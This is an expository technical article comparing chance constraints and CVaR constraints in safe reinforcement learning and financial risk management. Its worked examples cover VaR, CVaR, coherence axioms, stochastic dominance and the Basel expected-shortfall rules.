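# Chance constraints and CVaR constraints in policy optimisation: how they differ and what carries over between them

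## The decision problem and the two constraints

Policy optimisation is the search for a good rule for making a long series of decisions under uncertainty, such as how to steer a drone or run a battery on a power grid. A rule that performs well on average can still occasionally do serious damage, so designers often look for the best rule that also meets a safety requirement. One such requirement, a chance constraint, caps the probability that the damage in one run exceeds a limit. Another, a constraint on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), caps the average damage over the worst few per cent of runs. Both take a limit and a percentage as inputs, and researchers often use one in place of the other. With the same inputs, any rule that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint, but a rule that meets the chance constraint may violate the CVaR constraint.

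### Rewards, costs and the limit on the mean

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s, an agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the system moves at random to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a run, also called a "trajectory" or "episode", and the ordinary goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

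Safety is represented by a cost c(s, a), which is kept separate from the reward. One could instead subtract the cost from the reward, but would then have to choose how much weight to give it. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that tuning this weight can take too many resources, and that guessing it in advance can lead to unsafe policies or to training that makes no progress.

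The cumulative cost of a run is

C = c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, shrinks later costs. Whether to discount is a modelling choice. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, discount the cost in their CVaR problem, with finance and marketing in mind. They set γ = 1 in their chance-constrained problem, because in engineering a threat in the future often matters as much as one now. Either way C is random: the same policy produces cheap runs and expensive ones.

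Most work on safe reinforcement learning limits the mean of C, maximising expected reward subject to E[C] ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts this among the most popular of the seven formulations it reviews. It explains that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so the same tools handle both.

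A policy can have an acceptable mean cost even if its bad runs are terrible. If d = 10, a policy whose cost is 0 in 96% of runs and 100 in the other 4% has a mean cost of 4, well within the limit. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) gives overloads and failures as examples of rare events that an expected-cost limit leaves uncontrolled. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a limit on the mean also allows a safety violation in every run, provided the amounts are small enough.

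Lowering the limit on mean cost is a crude fix because it also excludes safe policies. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ 10) ≤ E[C]/10, so a mean of at most 0.5 guarantees that no more than 5% of runs exceed 10. But this limit also excludes a policy whose cost is exactly 1 in every run.

### The chance constraint, VaR and CVaR

Fix a tolerance ε, for instance 0.05. The chance constraint is

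P(C > d) ≤ ε,

and the left-hand side is the policy's violation probability. An equivalent statement uses value-at-risk (VaR), which is the smallest number that C exceeds with probability at most ε. In other words, VaR is the (1 − ε)-quantile of C. Since P(C > x) can only fall as x grows, P(C > d) ≤ ε holds exactly when d is at or above that smallest number, that is, when VaR ≤ d. Some risk communities prefer to work with VaR and others with probabilities, as Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, note.

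CVaR is the mean of the worst ε share of costs, and the CVaR constraint requires CVaR ≤ d. When ε = 1, that share includes every run, so the constraint limits the ordinary mean. As the tolerance ε shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst-case cost, so practically every run has to stay within d. The chance constraint approaches the same requirement as ε shrinks, but at ε = 1 every policy satisfies it.

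"The mean of the worst ε share" needs care when C has atoms, meaning single values that it takes with positive probability. Safety costs often have them. A collision count, for example, is a whole number, and under a decent policy it is 0 in most runs. For a continuous distribution, one can define CVaR as the average cost given that the cost is at least VaR. With atoms, this definition can give the wrong value, and the error can be large enough to change whether a policy satisfies the constraint.

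Consider a policy A that costs 0 with probability 0.96 and 12 with probability 0.04, again with d = 10 and ε = 0.05. Its VaR is 0, because C exceeds 0 in only 4% of runs. The average over runs that cost at least VaR is then the average over all runs, 0.48. The average over runs that cost strictly more than VaR is 12. Neither is the mean of the worst 5%. That group consists of the 4% of runs that cost 12 plus a further 1% that cost 0, so

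CVaR = (0.04 × 12 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 9.6.

The general definition splits the atom in this way, including only enough of the probability at VaR to fill the ε share. Sarykalin and colleagues write the result as a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the costs strictly above VaR. For policy A the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, which again gives 9.6. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, who introduced CVaR, extended it to discrete losses in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

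The same problem arises in decision processes. In *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Křetínský and Meggendorfer give an example with payoffs, where lower is worse. Under the naive definition, the supposed average of the worst share falls as the share grows to include better outcomes. Splitting the atom removes this anomaly and matches what most people would do with data. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) prove that the average of the worst ε share of a sample converges to the corrected value as the sample grows.

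There is a second way to write CVaR, and nearly every algorithm relies on it:

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)₊] / ε },

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number ν is a cut-off. For each candidate ν, the formula adds the cut-off to the average excess above it, scaled up by 1/ε. For policy A, ν = 0 gives 0 + 0.48/0.05 = 9.6, ν = 5 gives 5 + 0.28/0.05 = 10.6, and ν = 12 gives 12. The minimum is at ν = 0, which is the VaR, and this holds in general: VaR is always a minimising value. It need not be the only one. If policy A cost 12 in exactly 5% of runs, every ν from 0 to 12 would give the same value, 12. Acerbi and Tasche show that the minimisers always form such an interval of quantiles. The formula needs no separate rule for atoms, and it replaces a statement about the tail of a distribution with an ordinary expectation and one extra number to optimise.

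The meaning of the symbols varies between papers. In the CVaR problem of Chow and colleagues, α is the confidence level 1 − ε and β is the cost limit, while in their chance-constrained problem α is the cost limit and β is the tolerance.

### Why one constraint implies the other

The argument takes two lines.

1. VaR is a minimising cut-off, so CVaR = VaR + E[(C − VaR)₊]/ε, which is at least VaR.
2. If CVaR ≤ d, then VaR ≤ d, and so P(C > d) ≤ ε.

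Every policy that meets the CVaR constraint therefore meets the chance constraint with the same d and ε, so the CVaR constraint is a conservative approximation of the chance constraint. The converse fails because E[(C − VaR)₊]/ε can be arbitrarily large while VaR stays fixed.

Chow and colleagues write the chance constraint as P(C ≥ d) ≤ ε, with "at least" in place of "more than". Satisfying the CVaR constraint does not always guarantee this version. If d is 10, a policy that costs exactly 10 in every run has a CVaR of 10 and never exceeds 10, but it reaches 10 with probability 1. The two versions are equivalent when the cost is continuously distributed, but may differ when the cost counts events.

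Three policies show what the two constraints do in practice, with d = 10 and ε = 0.05 throughout.

| Policy | Cost of a run | Mean | P(C > 10) | VaR | CVaR | Chance constraint | CVaR constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (96%) or 12 (4%) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0 | 9.6 | met | met |
| B | 0 (96%) or 100 (4%) | 4 | 0.04 | 0 | 80 | met | broken |
| D | 9.5 (96%) or 10.7 (4%) | 9.55 | 0.04 | 9.5 | 10.46 | met | broken |

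Policy B, whose mean of 4 looked harmless, also satisfies the chance constraint. That constraint limits only how often an overrun happens, and under B it happens in 4% of runs. B would still satisfy it if the 100 were replaced by a million, although its mean would then be far above 10. So the chance constraint does not imply the ordinary limit on the mean. The CVaR constraint does, because the average of the worst runs is never below the average of all runs.

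Under the CVaR constraint, policy A passes and policy D fails, even though both exceed the limit in 4% of runs and D exceeds it by only 0.7, compared with 2 for A. CVaR averages over the worst 5% of runs, so it also includes 1% of runs that stay below the limit, and these cost 0 under A and 9.5 under D. Costs that the designer has declared acceptable can therefore determine whether a policy passes. Whether D deserves to fail depends on what the limit means. If 10 is a hard physical threshold and a cost of 9.5 does no harm, D looks better than A. If cost is money, D is more expensive, both in good runs and on average.

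### Two events that both count as a violation

Papers on chance constraints use "violation" for two events. One is that the total cost of a run ends above d, which suits harms that build up over many steps, such as battery wear. The other is that the run ever leaves a safe set, a region of states that the designer regards as acceptable. This suits harms such as collisions, where a single occurrence is enough. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat both for robots. They point out that a limit on expected cumulative cost can be set so that it implies the safe-set requirement, but the two are not equivalent.

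The safe-set event is a special case of the cost event. If each step in an unsafe state costs 1, every other step costs 0, and d = 0, then C > 0 exactly when the run has left the safe set at some point. With d = 10, a run could spend up to ten steps in unsafe states without counting as a violation.

This translation does not carry over to CVaR unchanged. With non-negative costs and d = 0, the constraint CVaR ≤ 0 allows no unsafe runs, whatever ε is. Suppose instead that a run has a total cost of 1 if it ever leaves the safe set and 0 otherwise, and that it leaves with probability p ≤ ε. The CVaR of the cost is then p/ε. Because all failures are equally severe, CVaR depends only on how likely failure is, and requiring CVaR ≤ d for some d below 1 is equivalent to p ≤ εd, a chance constraint with a smaller tolerance.

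Chance constraints are also linked to expected cost, because the probability of ever being in an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues describe how control researchers use this bound to replace the safe-set requirement, which is hard to handle directly, with an expected-cost constraint. The bound is loose when unsafe steps come in clusters, because a run with fifty unsafe steps counts fifty times rather than once. It becomes exact if the run ends at its first failure, and a chance constraint then needs no method beyond those for expected cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that with a cost of 1 on entering a failure state, expected cost is essentially the (discounted) probability of failure.

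### The risk of a run and the risk of a step

VaR and CVaR are applied to a random variable, which has to be specified. In the constraints above it is C, the cost of the whole run. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) instead applies CVaR to single-step rewards, pooled over all the steps of all runs. It also mentions a nested version, which works stage by stage, each time evaluating the risk of what is still to come.

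Two policies can have the same distribution of single-step costs but very different distributions of cost per run. Suppose a run has ten steps, and at each step the agent chooses between an action that costs 0 and one that costs 10. A spread-out policy takes the costly action exactly once per run, at a random step. An all-or-nothing policy takes it at every step in one run out of ten and never in the others. Under both policies, a tenth of all steps cost 10, so every risk measure on pooled single-step costs has the same value for both. The mean cost per run is also 10 for both. But the spread-out policy costs 10 in every run and meets both constraints with d = 10 and ε = 0.05, while the all-or-nothing policy costs 100 in a tenth of runs and violates both. Lee and colleagues reasonably present their choice as an advantage where the timing of losses matters, but a guarantee about single-step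 costs does not imply one about costs per run. The term "CVaR constraint" in a paper's abstract may refer to either kind of guarantee.

### Four tools

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the constraint into a penalty. The algorithm maximises expected reward minus λ times the violation, which is P(C > d) − ε for the chance constraint and CVaR − d for the CVaR constraint. It raises λ while the policy breaks the constraint and lowers λ, though never below zero, while there is slack. If the constraint instead limits expected cost, and reward and cost share a discount factor, this is equivalent to maximising a new per-step reward, r − λc, which any standard method can do. The violation terms of the chance and CVaR constraints do not split into per-step pieces in this way.

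The likelihood-ratio policy gradient gets round part of that difficulty. Suppose the policy π has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and g is any bounded function of a whole run. Then, under mild smoothness conditions on the policy,

∇E[g] = E[ g × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The probability of a run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the system's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient can be estimated by averaging over sampled runs, without knowing the transition probabilities. The function g need not be smooth, because the method differentiates the policy, not g. Mestres and colleagues use this to cover indicator functions, which are 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise. On paper, switching between the two constraints only requires changing g. Setting g to the indicator of C > d gives the gradient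 of the violation probability, and setting g = (C − ν)₊/ε gives the gradient of the CVaR formula at a fixed cut-off ν.

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, in expectation and with discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Expected cost is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the per-step costs, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. Lu and Yi recall that this makes the expected-cost problem with known transitions a linear program. The violation probability and the CVaR of C are not functions of the occupancy measure, since the spread-out and all-or-nothing policies have identical occupancy measures but only one of them satisfies the constraints. The all-or-nothing policy is an example of a policy mixture, because it randomly picks either the always-costly or the never-costly policy at the start and follows it throughout.

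Neither of those policies can work from the ordinary state alone, since each depends on what it has already done. An agent that has used 9 units of a budget of 10 may do well to act differently from one that has used 1, even in the same state. The budget-augmented state therefore adds the unspent part of the cost budget to the ordinary state. Without discounting, each step subtracts its cost from the budget. For the chance constraint, the budget starts at d, and a run violates the constraint if it ends with a negative balance. Lu and Yi use such a balance, rounded to a grid, to compute violation probabilities one step at a time, backwards from the end of the run. For CVaR, Chow and colleagues start the budget at the cut-off ν and penalise the size of the final deficit, divided by ε. Both methods update the budget in the same way, which lets step-by-step planning methods handle a requirement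 on the whole run. They differ in the starting balance and the final penalty, which is 1 for any deficit under the chance constraint and proportional to the deficit under CVaR.

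## The case for limiting how often the cost limit is exceeded

People who favour the chance constraint see it as a strength that it treats all overruns the same, regardless of size, because the requirements they have to meet often do too.

### Requirements stated as failure rates

Before NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course by checking whether its probability of landing safely was above a preset threshold. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, or tolerances ε of 0.09 and 0.04. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, cite these figures as typical of the way many fields state risk requirements. They reject a penalty for failure as arbitrary, and say the people responsible for a mission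 usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure.

Tangri and Calliess similarly argue that a bound on the probability of catastrophic failure is often a condition of deployment, so the designer has to meet it before maximising reward. Their examples are a margin call, in which a broker demands more collateral from an investor, and a robot that destroys its own parts. Lu and Yi point to reliability requirements in energy, transport and finance.

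Much of the case for limiting how often the cost limit is exceeded is a case against limiting the mean cost, and a CVaR constraint would also improve on that. For example, *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) describes a car route with a lower mean cost than the alternative but a longer tail, and that tail would raise the route's CVaR too.

Jung and colleagues give a further reason to prefer a probability limit to CVaR in some applications. An insurer setting a premium needs to know how much bad events cost, so it prefers CVaR. A company developing a self-driving car has to guarantee an accident probability, so it needs the quantile. The car example is not entirely clear-cut, because accidents range from scratched paint to deaths. The argument for a probability limit is strongest when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot colliding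 with an obstacle, which is the condition Chow and colleagues give for using VaR.

With such a state, nobody has to put a number on how bad each failure is. CVaR requires that number, and the choice of measure can decide whether a policy passes. For example, policy A costs 0 in 96% of runs and 12 in the other 4%, with d = 10 and ε = 0.05. If the cost is the speed at which a robot hits an obstacle, the CVaR is 9.6 and A passes. If the cost is instead the energy of the collision, which grows with the square of the speed, the limit becomes 100 and each collision costs 144, so the CVaR is 0.04 × 144 / 0.05 = 115.2 and A fails. The violation probability is 4% with either measure, so A satisfies the chance constraint in both cases.

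Any rescaling that preserves the order of costs leaves the chance constraint unchanged, as long as d is rescaled in the same way. Costs above d can also take any values, provided they stay above d. This is useful when a sensor saturates, or when people can't agree on what cost to assign to losing a spacecraft.

It also makes the constraint easy to audit. If 30 of 1,000 test runs exceed the limit, the observed violation rate is 3%, and the auditor and the designer do not have to agree on how serious those 30 were. Engineers can also combine the failure rates of different subsystems without a common scale of harm. If the landing has at most a 4% chance of failing and the drive to the target has at most a 3% chance, the mission has at most a 7% chance of failing. Engineers can then trade one risk against another. For example, Ono and colleagues mention that a more mobile rover would relax the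 requirement on landing accuracy.

### Failures can become more severe

The main objection is that the chance constraint does not account for how bad the failures are. Chow and colleagues make this point in financial terms, noting that VaR does not measure the costs beyond it and that a rare loss can still be large. Policy B, whose failures cost 100, meets the constraint with d = 10 and ε = 0.05. If someone had proposed B, an inspector could notice the 100 and reject it. But an optimiser searches all the policies the constraint permits, and it may find one much worse than B.

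Suppose no run's cost can exceed 1,000 and each unit of cost also earns one unit of reward. For example, driving faster wears out a vehicle but delivers more parcels. An optimiser that starts from policy B can then raise the reward in three steps without violating the chance constraint.

| Step | Cost of a run | P(C > 10) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy B | 0 (96%) or 100 (4%) | 0.04 | 4 |
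| Raise ordinary runs to the limit | 10 (96%) or 100 (4%) | 0.04 | 13.6 |
| Make failures as severe as possible | 10 (96%) or 1,000 (4%) | 0.04 | 49.6 |
| Use the whole tolerance | 10 (95%) or 1,000 (5%) | 0.05 | 59.5 |

The last policy chooses actions that do the maximum damage in one run out of twenty. Under a CVaR constraint with the same d and ε, the mean cost, and therefore the mean reward, could not exceed 10. Adjusting the Lagrange multiplier λ does not help, because the penalty depends only on how often runs exceed the limit. A higher λ can make failures rarer, but it does not penalise severe failures more than mild ones.

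The same thing can happen within a single run. In Lu and Yi's method, an exhausted budget is set to −1 and stays there, however large the overrun. With a single chance constraint, the best policy after even a slight overrun is therefore to maximise reward and ignore further costs.

This matters even when damage earns no reward directly, as long as preventing the worst damage is expensive. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) shows this for an investor who maximises the expected utility of final wealth while keeping the probability of ending below a floor at or below ε. The investor can buy protection against any state of the market, and protection against the worst states costs the most.

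When the constraint binds, the optimal plan divides the market's possible states into three groups. In good states, the investor behaves like an unconstrained investor with less wealth. In intermediate states, the investor ends exactly at the floor. In the worst states, which have a total probability of ε, the investor buys no protection. Paying for protection in the intermediate states leaves the investor with less wealth in the worst states than an unconstrained investor would have. For a standard family of utility functions, with a constant interest rate and a constant market price of risk, Basak and Shapiro prove that the expected extreme losses are at least as large as those of an unconstrained investor. They also find that when it is uncertain whether the investor will end above the floor, the investor may hold more stocks than an unconstrained investor would, in the hope of getting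 back to it.

Their remedy is to limit the expected shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices. The investor then has more wealth in the worst states than an unconstrained investor would. The remedy works because it accounts for the size of the loss, unlike the chance constraint.

*Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* replies that the problem disappears if the VaR limit is re-evaluated during trading, as is common practice. In that model, a trader under a VaR limit always takes less risk than an unconstrained trader, and extreme losses become less likely. A limit on the average tail loss can also be converted into an equivalent VaR limit, and vice versa.

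This is a good defence of how banks use VaR, but it does not justify a chance constraint on a whole run. If the limit resets each period, the tolerance applies only to that period. With twenty independent periods and a tolerance of 5% in each, the probability of at least one violation can reach 64%. If a robot must complete its mission without a collision, the designer still needs a constraint on the entire run, and the optimiser can still exploit that constraint.

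### Setting the limit at the level of catastrophe

One reply to the objection is that d was set too low. If a cost of 12 is tolerable and a cost of 100 is catastrophic, the designer should set d just below 100 and choose a much smaller tolerance, say 0.1%. Policy B then violates the constraint, because it costs 100 in 4% of runs.

This answers the objection where harm levels off. A lander that has crashed beyond repair cannot crash any worse, so an optimiser has nothing to gain from a more severe failure. But raising d removes control over all costs below it, so with d = 99, a policy with a cost of 98 in every run meets the constraint.

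Other harms, such as financial losses or pollution, have no obvious level beyond which further harm stops mattering. For these, raising d and reducing the tolerance still leaves the severity of failures above d unlimited. In the example where cost earns reward, if a run could cost up to a million, failures in 0.1% of runs could raise the mean reward by as much as 1,000. Maximising reward would then favour making those failures as severe as possible.

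### Several limits and stochastic dominance

A designer can instead keep the low limit and add higher ones with smaller tolerances. Lu and Yi's formulation already allows several chance constraints, each with its own cost, limit and tolerance. For instance, a designer might require

P(C > 10) ≤ 5%, P(C > 50) ≤ 1% and P(C > 200) ≤ 0.1%.

Policy B breaks the second requirement. If reward rises with cost and no run can cost more than 1,000, the best policy that meets the requirements has a cost of 10 in 95% of runs, 50 in 4%, 200 in 0.9% and 1,000 in 0.1%. Its mean reward is 14.3, compared with 59.5 under the single limit. The average cost of the worst 5% of runs falls from 1,000 to 96.

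A few chance constraints, together with a ceiling on the cost of any run, imply a bound on CVaR. Without the ceiling they imply no bound, because the costs in the worst 0.1% of runs could be arbitrarily large. *Optimization Under Probabilistic Envelope Constraints* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) studies requirements of this kind, with a probability guarantee for each level of violation.

Adding more and more limits leads to a stochastic-dominance constraint. The designer picks a benchmark cost Y, which is itself random, and requires

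P(C > x) ≤ P(Y > x) for every x.

This is the first-order version, which puts every quantile of C at or below the matching quantile of Y. The mean of Y, and its VaR and CVaR at every tolerance, are therefore upper bounds for those of C. For example, the three limits above, together with the ceiling of 1,000, are equivalent to dominance with a benchmark that costs 10, 50, 200 or 1,000 with probabilities 95%, 4%, 0.9% and 0.1%. *Bilevel Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) notes that a finite system of chance constraints can describe a first-order dominance constraint. This holds whenever the benchmark takes finitely many values.

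A space agency may provide one limit and one tolerance, but with three limits someone has to supply six numbers, a limit and a tolerance for each constraint. Deciding that costs above 200 may occur a tenth as often as costs above 50 is a judgement about relative severity, which the chance constraint was supposed to make unnecessary.

The benchmark can instead be an existing policy, which ensures that at least one policy meets the constraint. But first-order dominance is only a partial order, so it leaves many pairs of policies unranked. Policy D costs 9.5 in 96% of runs and 10.7 in the other 4%. If the benchmark is policy D, policy A fails because its cost exceeds 11 in 4% of runs and D's never does, even though A's mean cost is only 0.48 and D's is 9.55. Every added limit can exclude good policies in this way, and if no existing policy meets the benchmark, there may be no acceptable policy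 left.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the dominance requirement when training language models, because dominance leaves so many pairs unranked. The cost is a harmfulness score for each response, and the benchmark is the model before this training. The relaxed constraint adds up the amounts by which the new model's cost quantiles lie below the benchmark's, and requires the total to reach a set level.

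This relaxation counts improvements without subtracting deteriorations. If the benchmark costs 5 in every run, policy B's total is 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 from its low-cost runs, with nothing subtracted for the runs that cost 100. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive total does not certify dominance. Their trained models gave less harmful responses than the baselines, but the constraint alone does not guarantee that the worst responses improve.

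A milder requirement is second-order dominance, which for costs means

E[(C − x)₊] ≤ E[(Y − x)₊] for every x.

Second-order stochastic dominance compares the average excess above each cost level, while the first-order version compares how often costs exceed that level. *Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Elastic Shape Optimization* (2016) explains that the second-order version allows costs to exceed some level more often than the benchmark's do if there is compensation at higher levels. With policy B as the benchmark, a policy that costs 3 in every run fails the first-order test because it exceeds a cost of 0 more often than B does. It passes the second-order test, and it should, because its mean cost is 3 instead of 4 and it has no severe failures.

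Second-order dominance is also easier to compute. According to *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2022), the standard reformulation of the first-order version needs binary variables, while the second-order version needs only linear constraints. In both cases the number of extra variables grows with the square of the number of possible outcomes. A continuous benchmark gives infinitely many constraints, which *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa, 2025) reduces to a finite set of test points. But second-order dominance lacks the chance constraint's main attractions, because the excess depends on the units of cost and an auditor can't check the requirement by counting failures.

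*Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2018) shows that second-order dominance constraints are linear in the occupancy measure, so a linear program finds the optimal policy. But these constraints apply to the distribution of single-step rewards over time, so they cannot distinguish the spread-out policy from the all-or-nothing one, even though the two have very different costs per run.

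## The case for limiting the average cost of the worst runs

Second-order dominance is equivalent to keeping the CVaR of C at or below the benchmark's CVaR at every tolerance. A CVaR constraint makes this comparison only at the chosen ε, with the number d in place of the benchmark's CVaR. This is enough to make severe failures count more against the limit than mild ones, which a single chance constraint cannot do.

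### Trading severity against frequency

If a policy costs K with probability p, no larger than ε, and otherwise costs nothing, its CVaR is pK/ε, so it meets the constraint when pK ≤ εd. With d = 10 and ε = 0.05, pK can be at most 0.5, so the highest allowed probability of failure is inversely proportional to its cost. Failures that cost 12 may occur in about 4.2% of runs, failures that cost 100 in 0.5%, and failures that cost 1,000 in 0.05%.

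Under a chance constraint, all three kinds of failure could occur in 5% of runs. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, objects that a required probability of compliance does not distinguish an inconvenience from a disaster. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give an extreme example. One option costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At ε = 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so VaR favours the second. CVaR is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second. The example depends on a tolerance larger than the probability of the catastrophe, and at ε = 0.1 VaR would also favour the first option.

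That sensitivity to the tolerance ε is a weakness of VaR. Policy B costs 0 in 96% of runs and 100 in the other 4%, so its VaR is 0 at a tolerance of 4% and 100 at 3.9%. Its CVaR rises continuously from 80 to 100 as the tolerance falls from 5% to 4%, and then stays at 100. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* proves that CVaR varies continuously with the tolerance for any loss with a finite mean. This stability is useful because few designers could justify choosing 4% over 3.9%.

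### The four axioms of coherence

The other main argument for CVaR comes from finance. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, propose four properties that a measure of risk should have, and call a measure with all four "coherent". In terms of costs, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one policy costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its risk is at least as high.
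- Translation invariance: adding a fixed cost to every run raises the risk by that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all costs by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Majumdar and Pavone explain the axioms with an imaginary agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. The risk is the size of the deposit. Even the axioms that may look obvious need stating, because a popular measure in robotics, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, violates the first. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations, and another costs 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same situations. The mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second. The measure therefore rates the second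 controller as less risky, although it never costs less than the first and sometimes costs more.

VaR satisfies the first three axioms but not subadditivity. CVaR satisfies all four, as long as its definition splits probability atoms correctly. The ordinary mean and the worst-case cost are also coherent, although Rockafellar calls the mean "feeble" as a measure of risk. Coherence is therefore a reason to limit CVaR rather than VaR, but only the argument about severity gives a reason to limit CVaR rather than the mean.

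Every coherent risk measure that satisfies two further axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tolerances. Majumdar and Pavone give these axioms: risk depends only on the distribution of costs, and the risks of two costs that always rise and fall together add up exactly. CVaR also equals the highest mean cost over a set of reweighted probabilities, which is useful when the model may be wrong.

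### Fleets, subtasks and single missions

Suppose two robots follow policy B independently, and their owner pays for both. At ε = 0.05, the risks are:

| | Each robot | Sum of the two | Both robots together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

At least one robot fails with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the VaR of the total is 100. Both fail with probability 0.16%. The worst 5% of outcomes therefore consist of 0.16% that cost 200 and 4.84% that cost 100, and

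CVaR = (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2.

The VaR of 100 for the pair is accurate, but it can't be inferred from the two separate values of 0. In a fleet of 50 such robots, at least one fails 87% of the time, even though each one meets the chance constraint with d = 10 and ε = 0.05.

With CVaR, the owner can divide a fleet-wide limit among the robots. If each robot meets its own limit at ε = 0.05, the fleet meets the sum of those limits at ε = 0.05, even if the failures are correlated. For example, if the two robots always failed together, the CVaR of the total would be exactly 160. An owner can also divide a chance constraint, but has to divide the tolerance as well as the limit. To guarantee a 5% tolerance for a fleet of 50 without assuming independence, the owner would have to give each robot a tolerance of about 0.1%. The same applies to a single robot if separate teams design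 its subtasks and the costs of those subtasks add up.

Subadditivity matters much less for one mission with one limit. C is already the total over all steps, and the constraint applies to it directly, so there are no separate risks to add. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that the axiom makes sense for low-level control. A humanoid robot may have to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, but it can't do these separately, so it is unclear what adding their separate risks would mean. Subadditivity also doesn't cover policy mixtures, which mix the distributions of two costs instead of adding the costs.

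Some critics doubt the subadditivity axiom even in finance. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, argues that bank mergers can create extra risk. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* shows that under a subadditive capital rule, a merger can increase the risk that capital falls short. The merged firm may hold less capital than the two firms held separately, and this reduction can outweigh the benefit of pooling their losses. For a fleet, whether the axiom fits depends largely on whether one robot's good run can make up for another's bad one, which is possible when the bad run loses money but not when it injures bystanders.

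### Who uses CVaR, and for what reasons

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, recommend choosing a portfolio by minimising CVaR instead of VaR. Besides the arguments from severity and coherence, they give a computational one. VaR can have many local minima as a function of the portfolio, whereas CVaR is convex whenever the loss is convex in the portfolio, so any local minimum is global.

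This computational advantage does not automatically carry over to policies. An investor's choice of portfolio does not change the probabilities of market movements, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* describes that independence as essential to the main convexity results. A policy does change how likely each state is, a difference between finance and decision processes that Křetínský and Meggendorfer point out. The argument about severity does not depend on this difference.

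Rockafellar and Uryasev also show that minimising VaR and minimising CVaR give the same portfolio if losses are normally distributed and the required return is binding. For a normally distributed cost, the 5% VaR is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean and the 5% CVaR is 2.06, so a CVaR constraint at 5% is equivalent to a chance constraint at about 2%. CVaR adds something new only when the policies' cost distributions differ in the shape of their tails.

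Bank regulators have switched to CVaR, which they call expected shortfall. The crisis of 2007–08 showed that the rules on capital for trading losses were weak. After reviewing them, the Basel Committee published *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016), which requires banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall. A later revision kept this requirement, as does the Committee's *Internal models approach*, the version in effect since January 2023. Wang and Zitikis (2020) conclude that expected shortfall has become the most important risk measure in banking practice.

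According to AnalystPrep's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*, a study guide, the risk measure changed from VaR at a tolerance of 1% to expected shortfall at 2.5%. Critics had argued that VaR did not ensure that banks held enough capital to survive rare, large losses and gave them no incentive to monitor such losses. For normally distributed losses, the old measure is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the new one is 2.34, so the two differ mainly when tails are heavier than normal.

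The regulators' wording is a poor choice for safety constraints, though. The BIS, the international bank that hosts the Committee, defines expected shortfall as an average of the losses exceeding VaR. When the cost has atoms, this average can differ from CVaR, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* shows that the average is not coherent.

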